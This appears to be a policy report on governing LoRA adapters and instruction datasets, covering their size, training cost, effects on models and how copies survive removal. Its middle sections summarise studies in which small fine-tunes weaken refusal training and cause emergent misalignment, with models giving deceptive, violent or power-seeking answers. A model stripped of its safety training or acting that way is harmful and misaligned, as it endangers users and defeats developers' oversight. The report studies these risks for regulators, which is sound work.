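# Governing small, copyable AI artifacts: adapters and instruction datasets

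## What adapters and instruction datasets are, and how small they get

An adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how an existing AI model behaves. An instruction dataset is a collection of example requests and answers that developers use to train such a change. This report calls either one an "artifact". Both come from how people now build AI systems. A company trains one large model at great expense, and then the company, its customers or strangers adjust it cheaply for particular jobs and share the adjustments as separate files. Most of these files do something routine, such as teaching a model a firm's house style, but a few could do harm. Governments try to control weapon designs and hacking tools, and whether they can also control harmful artifacts depends a good deal on what the files contain and how big they are.

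A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which software arranges into grids, or matrices. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token into a row of numbers, multiplies that row by one matrix after another, and ends with a prediction of the next token. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the predictions improve. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes training a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba on more than 7 trillion tokens.

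Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a comparatively small amount of data. Developers often reserve "base model" for a model that has had only its first training and has not yet been taught to follow instructions. This report uses the term for any trained model that someone attaches an adapter to or fine-tunes on a dataset, because the wider sense is more useful for questions of control. Some base models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the parameters, usually from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Others are closed-weight, which means that the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and customers can only send text in and get text back.

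### LoRA and the size of an ordinary adapter

Fine-tuning in its plainest form changes every parameter, so the result is a file as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way round this that has since become the commonest kind of adapter. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. The trainer freezes the base model and, for each matrix to be adapted, learns a correction that takes very few numbers to write down:

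W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the frozen matrix, which takes in d_in numbers and outputs d_out numbers, and W′ replaces it in the adapted model. A and B are thin matrices learned in training. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, so their product BA, the correction, has the same shape as W. The trainer chooses the rank r, a small whole number that limits how complex the correction can be. The constant α sets how strongly the correction counts, and dividing it by r reduces the retuning needed when the rank changes. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered base model.

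A has r × d_in numbers and B has r × d_out, so the adapter adds r(d_in + d_out) numbers for each matrix W it adapts, compared with the d_in × d_out numbers in W. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, a rank 1 adapter has 7,168 numbers, while W has 12.8 million.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024, makes a good worked example because researchers use it so much. It has 28 layers, and each layer has seven matrices that trainers commonly adapt. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, lists the dimensions, from which the cost of a rank-1 adapter follows:

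| Matrix | d_in | d_out | d_in + d_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 3,584 | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| Key | 3,584 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Value | 3,584 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Output | 3,584 | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| Gate | 3,584 | 18,944 | 22,528 |
| Up | 3,584 | 18,944 | 22,528 |
| Down | 18,944 | 3,584 | 22,528 |
| One layer | | | 90,112 |

Across the model's 28 layers, the adapter has about 2.5 million numbers at rank 1 and about 81 million at rank 32. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports the same counts for this model. At two bytes a number, a usual precision, the rank-1 adapter takes up about 5 MB and the rank-32 adapter about 160 MB. Qwen reports 7.61 billion parameters for the base model, or about 15 GB at the same precision, and the four weight files on its download page total 15.2 GB. The rank-1 adapter is therefore about one three-thousandth the size of the base model and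 can be sent as an email attachment. The rank-32 adapter is too large for most mail services but can easily be shared through a download link.

Apple let app developers train adapters for the language model on its phones and computers, and estimated that each adapter would take up about 160 MB, according to Crosley's guide for developers. For GPT-3, a far larger model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix at rank 4, which cut the file they had to save from 350 GB to 35 MB. They note that anyone running the adapted model still needs the original 350 GB model.

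Small adapters can be effective. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on the four models they tried. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters on the attention matrices alone (the first four in the table) did worse, but that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, even at small ranks, for reinforcement learning, where a model practises and training rewards its successes.

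An adapter can stay a separate file, so one copy of the base model can serve many of them. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (Ge, 2026), a model could switch between two adapters in the middle of a task. One was trained for translating data into an invented format. The base model got none of 50 such translations right, and with the adapter it got 23. But anyone can also add BA to W and save the sum. What circulates then is a full-sized model that looks like any other, and a rule written for adapters would not cover it.

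### Thirteen numbers

LoRA has a floor, because even at rank 1 the count depends on the width of the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went under it with a method they call TinyLoRA. The software first factors each frozen matrix W by singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that picks out the directions along which the matrix acts most strongly, and keeps the top two. Call the factors U, Σ and V. Between them it places a weighted sum of small random matrices P₁ to P_u that nobody ever trains:

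W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Training changes only the weights v₁ to v_u, and many matrices across the model can share them. Morris and colleagues trained 13 such weights, at two bytes each (26 bytes in all), and brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. The model has 7.6 billion parameters, which they round up to 8 billion.

The 26 bytes probably contributed very little of that 91%. Morris and colleagues give the unmodified model's score as 76% in their text and 88.2% in their table, and Kulkarni and colleagues, who tested the same model eight months later, got about 91%. In the harder tests, training 13 numbers raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. But in Kulkarni and colleagues' results, the unmodified model averages 51.4% on the same six benchmarks when it always picks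 its likeliest next token. The two teams used different test set-ups, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the apparent gain came from how each team posed and marked the questions.

Kulkarni and colleagues found cleaner evidence using the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not been tuned to follow instructions. When the model sampled its answers with some randomness, training four numbers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a harder test, by 7 to 10 points, depending on the training method. An ordinary adapter of 81 million numbers raised it by 28.5 points. When the model always picked the most likely token, the gain from four numbers shrank to about 2 points. On comparable models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, training four numbers or fewer changed accuracy on the two main tests by at most 1.9 points.

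A handful of numbers can therefore improve some models usefully on some tasks. Morris and colleagues suspect that the base model already had the knowledge and that training changed only the style, for instance by making answers longer. It is hard to see how else 208 bits could have this effect. They tested only mathematics. They also found that the result depends on reinforcement learning, which grades each attempt simply as right or wrong. Training on worked answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, presumably because the model must learn every word of every answer, relevant or not.

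The 26 bytes are useless without the same base model, code that factors its matrices and applies the formula, the pattern by which matrices share the weights, and the same fixed random matrices, or the seed and procedure that regenerate them. But Kulkarni and colleagues found that different models of graphics processor gave different signs for 7 to 15% of the vectors in the factoring step, which is enough to turn the same trained numbers into a different change. Their exported adapters therefore store one of the factors. By the count above, such an adapter takes about 10 MB when written out in full as a rank-2 LoRA.

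In practice, an adapter is a file measured in megabytes. But two people who have agreed on everything else beforehand could send the change it makes to a model in a text message, and nobody who intercepted the message could tell what it was.

### Instruction datasets

Yang and colleagues define an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning as a set of pairs, each containing an instruction and a satisfactory response to it. One record might pair the instruction "Turn this into a polite email: the heating in flat 6 has failed again" with the response "Dear Ms Okafor, I am sorry to trouble you again, but the heating in flat 6 has stopped working. Could you send someone this week?" Training adjusts the model until, given the instruction, it assigns high probability to each token of the response. After training on enough similar records, the model also writes polite emails for requests that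 were not in the dataset.

That record is about 200 characters long, so a thousand like it would take up only 0.2 MB. Records that teach a longer skill, with the reasoning written out, might be 1,000 tokens each. At roughly four characters per token, a thousand of these would take up about 4 MB, and much less with ordinary compression. A thousand is a sensible number to assume because Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found 1,000 examples sufficient for supervised training on reasoning. Other projects use more. For example, Ge trained each adapter on 20,000 records.

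In bytes, then, a dataset and a small adapter are much alike. They differ in ways that matter more for control.

An adapter is a set of corrections to the weights of one base model, and it usually does not fit any other. For example, an adapter made for matrices 3,584 wide will not load onto Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model, whose matrices are 8,192 wide. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that the newer family keeps the older one's architecture, so an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B also has the right dimensions for Qwen2-7B, but the two models have different weights and the adapter may not work as intended. Apple's documentation, as quoted by Crosley, says that each adapter works with a single version of the system model and that developers must train a new one for every new version. Apple has since ended support for adapters, according to a reply in its *Adapter Training Toolkit* forum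 thread, and the notice on its *Foundation Models adapter training* page states that the last toolkit does not work with version 27 of its operating systems or later. Apple could do this because it controls the base model on its customers' devices. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model that thousands of people have already saved.

Inspectors also can't tell what an adapter does by reading the file. It contains millions of small decimals, which could make a model write polite emails or remove its safety training.

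A dataset is plain text, so a customs officer, a judge or a website moderator can read it, though reading it does not always reveal what it will do to a model. It also outlasts any particular base model, because the next one can be trained on the same text. Kulkarni and colleagues trained four base models from four developers on one set of mathematics problems, and the benefit was very uneven. With rank-32 adapters, the Llama and Mistral models each gained about 19 points on GSM8K, while the DeepSeek model gained about 2.

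### The computation behind a small run

Several laws and proposals single out AI models by the amount of computation that went into training them, so it helps to know what a small fine-tuning run uses. The standard estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, a forward pass through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations, and the backward pass that works out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Take a model of 8 billion parameters and 3 million tokens, which is what a thousand records of 1,000 tokens come to if the model goes through them three times:

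6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

This estimate is somewhat too high for LoRA, because the trainer doesn't need to compute updates for the frozen weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the Thinking Machines research, puts the saving at about a third, which leaves roughly 10¹⁷. For the initial training of Qwen2-7B on 7 trillion tokens, the same formula gives about 3 × 10²³, or about two million times as much.

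The smallest adapters can take more computation to train than larger ones. In the experiments of Kulkarni and colleagues, a typical reinforcement learning run generated about 101,000 practice answers of up to 1,024 tokens each. At the four forward passes per token that they count, that could reach 6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model, about forty times as many as the supervised run above, to produce an adapter of a few bytes. A rule based on file size would therefore classify the same adapter quite differently from a rule based on computation, though both figures are tiny compared with those for the base model.

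### Four words for control

An export control requires government permission before an item, software or information goes to a foreign country or person. A permit is a government's permission to export, release or hold something. Licence terms are the private conditions a rights holder attaches to the use of a model or dataset. For example, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists the Apache 2.0 licence for the 7B model. Provenance is a record or test of where an artifact came from and what went into it.

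## What a small artifact can change in a model

Small artifacts can greatly change a model's behaviour, for better or worse. The size of the change depends at least as much on the base model as on the size of the file, so it is hard to classify an artifact as harmful once and for all.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned a chatbot on 1,000 examples, when other developers were using up to several million. They took most of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote 200 themselves. The full dataset was about 750,000 tokens, or roughly 3 MB of text. The base model was Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has 65 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. Crowd workers compared the tuned model's answers to 300 requests with those of other systems. They rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time,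 and at least as good as those of an older OpenAI model trained on human feedback 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer it to a version of LLaMA 65B tuned on 52,000 examples.

Preferences can mislead, though. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares two copies of Llama-3 8B, one tuned on *LIMA*'s dataset and one on 1,000 mathematics problems. When both answered mathematics questions, an AI judge preferred the first copy's answers, even though many of them were wrong. A thousand general examples can evidently teach a model to write like an assistant without necessarily making its answers more correct.

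In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used tests with right answers to measure the effect of training on a small dataset. Their dataset, s1K, pairs 1,000 hard questions, mostly from mathematics and the sciences, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on it took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They also trained the model on 1,000 questions picked at random from the same pool of 59,000, and on the whole pool. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school competition), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond (198 science questions at doctoral level).

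| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

After training on s1K, the model solved 15 AIME problems, up from 8. Training on the full pool took more than fifty times as much processor time, and the model solved only one more problem. These differences are rough because there are so few problems, but a rule that counted examples would rank the two datasets far apart even though they have about the same effect. Dataset size does matter at a larger scale. A DeepSeek model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME.

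### Narrow skills for agents

Ge trained rank-16 adapters for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor. The base model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Besides the adapter for an invented data format, Ge trained one for an invented programming language. The base model passed none of 500 program tests on its own and 290 with this adapter.

Both adapters badly damaged the model's performance on ordinary tasks when they stayed on. With the programming adapter loaded, the model passed only 7.3% of a set of ordinary Python exercises. With the data-format adapter loaded, it failed all 50 control tasks, which used normal formats, while the base model completed 42. But when the agent could switch adapters during a task, it completed 116 of 200 tasks, compared with 64 for the base model and 75 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The tasks were synthetic and Ge trained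 each adapter only once. Still, the result makes it less reassuring that a narrow adapter spoils the model for everything else, because its user can turn it off between uses.

### Weakened refusals

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as 10 harmful examples could compromise this training. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) measures a similar effect on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024. With rank-8 adapters trained on 200 examples, the model complied with 26.6% of 330 harmful instructions on average, compared with 11.2% with adapters from ordinary fine-tuning. Each adapter has about 2.3 million numbers, which take up less than 5 MB at two bytes each. Longer training raised compliance until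 the effect levelled off.

The 15-percentage-point increase was measured by an automatic classifier. A second AI judge measured an increase of 11 points on a sample. Both judges measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer would help anyone do harm. A model with 3 billion parameters often contains little dangerous knowledge.

The evidence for newer and larger models is less direct. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used rank-32 adapters to fine-tune eight open-weight models on 13 datasets of bad conduct. Averaged over the datasets, the changes in the models' refusal rates ranged only from a 6.3-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, and all three of Google's Gemma models refused slightly more. Most of the datasets weren't designed to weaken refusals, so the result doesn't show that newer models would resist an artifact made for that purpose.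 In several of the eight models, the refusal rate held steady while conduct got worse in other ways.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers call a model misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving or threatening its users. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code, and it then gave violent and power-seeking answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named the effect emergent misalignment. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

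The first reports made the effect look more regular than it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team chose its eight main questions because the answers were interesting. On those questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, using 5,400 code examples and, for the open-weight models, rank-32 adapters. Any fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safety training, so they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. An AI judge scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed an opening about a betrayal of trust with the end of a friendship after training on secure code, and with an armed confrontation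 after training on insecure code.

The gap between the two copies averaged 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.4 for GPT-4o. But only two of the 12 open-weight models showed a significant gap in both training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. Training on reckless medical advice had a far stronger effect than training on code and misaligned all 12 models. Part of the reason may be that the test questions are about safety and harm, which is close to what the models learned from the medical data.

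Larger models became more misaligned in both experiments, with a correlation between size and severity of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, so stopping training at step 8 of 40 would have avoided it. With medical advice, no stopping point both kept 90% of the task and avoided misalignment.

Fine-tuning on other narrow subjects can also cause emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Researchers have even produced emergent misalignment with data in which each example looks harmless on its own.

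Domingues and colleagues give the broadest comparison across base models. They tested eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each kind they measured how far fine-tuning moved the model towards the worst possible result:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers scored near zero, so the change came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

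Averaged over all the datasets, scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may just be mistakes. The two newest models changed least. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.079 overall but 0.425 on deception, where its rate was already high. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may have more to do with the adapter than the model. In 48 of its 64 layers, the model combines information across the text using a mechanism other than ordinary attention. The adapter did not change that mechanism, so another kind of adapter might have a larger effect.

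Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and the harm. For code, Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters. The largest model in Domingues and colleagues' later study has 70 billion, which partly reconciles the two results. Both studies found that insecure code has little effect on models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, at least on open-ended questions. The medical results are harder to reconcile, and the two teams used different models and tests.

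The base model clearly matters, but nobody yet knows which of its features matter most. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's answers after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity on the same questions before fine-tuning. Starting out well behaved does not protect a model from becoming misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) covers four models with different initial training, some much better behaved than others, and all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

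### Bringing out abilities or adding them

The superficial alignment hypothesis would explain how so little data can do so much. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training, and that later tuning only teaches it which style and format to use. Muennighoff and colleagues think s1K worked in a similar way, by activating an ability to reason that was already there. Their own check of the dataset supports this, since it found that only 53.6% of the solutions are correct. A model could hardly learn much new mathematics from data with so many errors, but it could learn to work at length and check its steps.

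"Nearly all" and "abilities" are vague, and for years the two sides of this dispute argued past each other. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the hypothesis into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with that model's help:

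C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and P is the program, which can contain compressed examples, an adapter or a prompt. If a short program is enough to reach the target score, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so every measured length is an upper bound on it.

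Some of the programs are tiny. Before tuning, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K's word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Another of about 500 bytes raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. No program tested got an untrained version of Olmo3-7B, with random weights, past 1.1% on GSM8K, while the trained version reached 67.6%.

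Gaining the last few points on a benchmark can take a much longer program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed one of about 6 GB to reach its best GSM8K score. After its developers trained it further, programs longer than about a kilobyte added little. That training included GSM8K's training problems, which may partly explain the result.

Reinforcement learning and supervised training, the two main ways of training an adapter, also differ in how much they can add. Morris and colleagues compared them on GSM8K, starting from their lower baseline of 76%. With 13 trained numbers, the model scored 91% after reinforcement learning but only 83% after supervised training on worked answers. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised training needed the far larger updates described earlier to catch up. Reinforcement learning has little to store because it rewards answers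 that the model already produces some of the time, whereas worked answers can contain things the model would never have written.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, compared supervised training with reinforcement learning by hiding random codes in the training data of a small Qwen model. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a correct code and so received almost no reward. On three-digit addition, which the model already got mostly right, both methods reached about the same accuracy, but supervised training stored roughly three times as much detail about its particular examples.

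So small artifacts can add knowledge, and the hypothesis is wrong if it means otherwise. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on invented names and telephone numbers, which neither model could have known. The adapters stored them, up to a limit that rose with the rank. They could also store the content of recent research papers, and the wording of the training data made a large difference. Llama scored 3.2 on questions about the papers when trained on their raw text, and 6.8 when the training data also included questions, summaries and paraphrases of the same content.

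Tan and colleagues put the capacity of a LoRA adapter at 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number. By extrapolation, a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 MB of data, enough for several long technical manuals. This capacity barely depends on what the base model has learned. Once the researchers let training adjust the scale of the model's outputs, an adapter on a small network with random weights stored slightly more data than an adapter on a trained network of the same design.

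Storing a manual is still a long way from being able to use it. Ge's adapters fall somewhere between the two. The invented languages were JSON and Python with the symbols and keywords swapped around, so the model could draw on what it already knew about programming. The evidence fits the view that the artifact can supply facts, within its capacity, while the base model supplies most of the skill in using them.

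### The same artifact on a stronger model

An artifact's danger therefore depends on its base model, in ways that vary by artifact. An artifact that weakens refusals gives access to whatever the model already knows, which may be of little use to an attacker if the model has only 3 billion parameters. The same 200 examples could do far more harm if they also worked on a model that can plan an attack or troubleshoot an experiment. Their owner would have to train a new adapter for that model, but a run of that size can take little time, as s1K shows.

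Stronger models may also respond more readily to small artifacts. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of their best score. Back and colleagues found that larger models generally learned more from the same text, though the improvement was uneven between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. But the newest models in Domingues and colleagues' study were the least affected by bad data, so a more capable model will not always be easier to corrupt, and someone has to test each combination of model and artifact.

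The base model matters less when an artifact is dangerous because of the facts it contains. If a dataset sets out a dangerous procedure, anyone who can read it could misuse it without a model, and governments already have rules for documents of that kind. An adapter trained on that dataset is in effect a copy that nobody can read without the right base model.

A regulator who assesses an artifact that brings out a model's abilities can therefore judge its effects only on the base models that exist at the time. A dataset judged harmless this year may need a new assessment when the next strong open-weight model appears, even if the dataset has not changed.

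## How copies spread, survive removal and get remade

By the time a regulator decides that an artifact is dangerous, other people may already have it. Artifacts spread in three ways. People can copy the file exactly. They can repackage it, for example by changing its format or merging an adapter into its base model, so that it does nearly the same thing but its bytes differ. People who have never had the file can also make a new one that does the same job. A rule that stops one kind of spread may have no effect on the other two.

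### Exact copies

Exact copies are the easiest to recognise. Software can reduce any file to a hash, a short string of characters that is in practice unique to its contents. Hugging Face already compares hashes to avoid storing the same upload twice, according to *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025). A host that knows one harmful file could therefore find every exact copy on its own servers with very little computation, but it can't search other hosts' servers.

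Copies of image datasets can remain available after the originals are withdrawn. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that went offline in June 2019 after reporting in the *Financial Times*. In 2020, people could still download it and datasets derived from it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a study of three withdrawn datasets, two of which remained widely available through file-sharing sites and derived datasets. Published papers continued to use them hundreds of times. But withdrawal only stops the original source from offering the files, so these cases provide little evidence about what happens when a government pursues the copies.

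Instruction datasets can also survive inside other datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) starts from 83 datasets and traces what each was built from. It records, among other relations, where a new dataset includes older data unchanged. An order to remove the older dataset by name would miss those copies.

### Repackaged copies

People usually repackage models for convenience. The most common method is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits so that the model can run on an ordinary computer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) attribute over 22% of recent Hugging Face downloads to three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models.

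Checking files against a list of hashes can miss repackaged copies of a model. In August 2026, *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories (pages where users publish files) in one popular format for quantized models. It found 738 cases in which different publishers offered the same model with the same quantization setting. In 724 of them (98.1%), the publishers shared no identical file. The contents were still similar, so a host could find many of these copies by comparing the parameters, but that takes more work than checking hashes.

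The most detailed count of repackaging is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a September study of models that people have deliberately altered to refuse fewer requests. It covers repositories published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything from 15 known prolific producers. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 repositories and rejected 30% as false positives. The other 12,360 fell into four groups:

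| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Altered original models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

That is about 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, but the copies are very unevenly spread. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model, while everyone else's models averaged fewer than two.

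At least 1,055 producers made the originals, and 61% published only one. At least 1,011 redistributors copied them, but three of these made 52% of the copies. Only 24% of producers also repackaged models. The largest redistributor takes requests from the public. Another of the top three converts models of every kind, and altered models make up only 6% of its output, so it may not look closely at what the altered models do.

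10a Labs concludes that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce availability, because copies remain on other accounts and sites. That is plausible, but the researchers did not check by following a sample of models after removal. After they collected their data, one of the three big redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. They say the models persist elsewhere but do not count how many. Because copying is concentrated, enforcers would affect far more copies by acting against the three redistributors than against three typical producers. Even without those three, 3,959 copies would remain, more than one per original on average.

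The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use or recommend altered models, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the sharpest increase in altered models and coincided with the growth of a separate registry that lets developers install a model with one command. In their documentation, 43% of the applications mention that registry and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Convenience seems to matter more to developers than the number of models, so removing the convenient copies might reduce use even if others survive.

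These counts are rough because they come from a single pass by one AI classifier, which nobody checked against human judgements, and they leave out private repositories and other model-hosting sites. They also mostly cover full models. People have less reason to compress adapters, which are already small, so the figure of 2.4 is only a guide to how adapters spread.

### How many adapters there are

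Many model pages on Hugging Face name the parent model, the one the new model was made from. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used these records to count 270,177 adapters on 3 February 2026, more than the 243,502 fully fine-tuned models or the 124,908 quantized ones. The true number is probably higher, because naming a parent is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent.

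The records contain less information about how often people copy each adapter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found adapters and quantized models far less likely than fine-tuned models to have descendants of their own. But someone who uploads an adapter again under another name doesn't have to declare where it came from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) also deliberately excludes repackaged copies because they would inflate the number of derivatives. That makes sense for measuring a model's influence, but not for measuring how hard the model is to remove.

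Demand is concentrated on a few adapters. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) listed 8,530 adapter repositories for seven popular base models on 24 November 2026 and analysed the 7,051 with usable LoRA settings. Ten authors had published 32% of these, and 1% of the adapters received 30% of the previous month's downloads. Most adapters therefore probably have few copies in private hands, while a popular one could have thousands.

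### A simple model of survival

Suppose that n copies of an artifact are online and that a removal campaign takes down each one independently with probability p. The campaign removes all of them with probability pⁿ, so the probability S that at least one survives is:

S = 1 − pⁿ

If a removal campaign has a 90% chance of removing each copy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy survives is 27% for 3 copies, 65% for 10 and 96% for 30. To get that chance below 5% for 30 copies, the campaign would need a success rate above 99.8% on each one.

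An original model with 2.4 repackaged copies makes 3.4 copies in total, so S = 30% at the same p. For the producer whose models each had more than nine copies, S is about 67%. A campaign that finds nine in ten copies would therefore remove every copy of most ordinary models from public sites, but leave at least one copy of most heavily copied models, which are probably the ones people want most.

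However, copies on the same host are not independent. If one host holds all the copies and removes them together with probability q, then S = 1 − q. At q = 0.9, S is 10% even for 30 copies. If the copies are spread over k hosts that each act independently in this way, S = 1 − qᵏ, which depends on the number of hosts but not on the number of copies. All 8,164 repackaged copies in the study were on Hugging Face, so one company could in principle have removed them all. It would have needed a way to recognise them beyond hashes alone, and a removal policy that allowed it.

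Private copies change the question. A takedown cannot reach a file on somebody's laptop, so if even one private copy exists, the artifact survives. What remains uncertain is whether it becomes public again. If m people have private copies and each uploads theirs within a year with probability s, independently of the others, the artifact stays or becomes available with probability:

1 − pⁿ(1 − s)ᵐ

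With 100 holders and s = 1%, this probability is 63% even if the campaign removes every public copy. The values of p, q and s are only illustrations, but private copies can build up easily. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) collected 958 adapters that strangers had made for a single base model, to study whether combining them was useful. Speed therefore matters a good deal, because a host can still eliminate a file if it acts before anyone has downloaded it.

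### What it costs to make another

Removing every copy of an artifact achieves little if someone can cheaply make it again. For an instruction dataset, the main expense is often generating the examples with an AI model. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) puts this cost at about 1.5 cents per conversation, including rejected ones, so a thousand would cost about $15. Short texts cost much less. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports a cost of about $300 for roughly 840,000 topic labels.

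Training can cost even less. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) reports training a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters in 42 seconds, using 270 questions and answers. At $2 an hour for the graphics processor, that costs about 2 cents. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes 108 adapters for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each of which took three to four hours to train. Training eight at once on a rented machine with eight processors cost about $9 per adapter. Training one at a time, with the other seven processors idle, would have cost about $75 per adapter.

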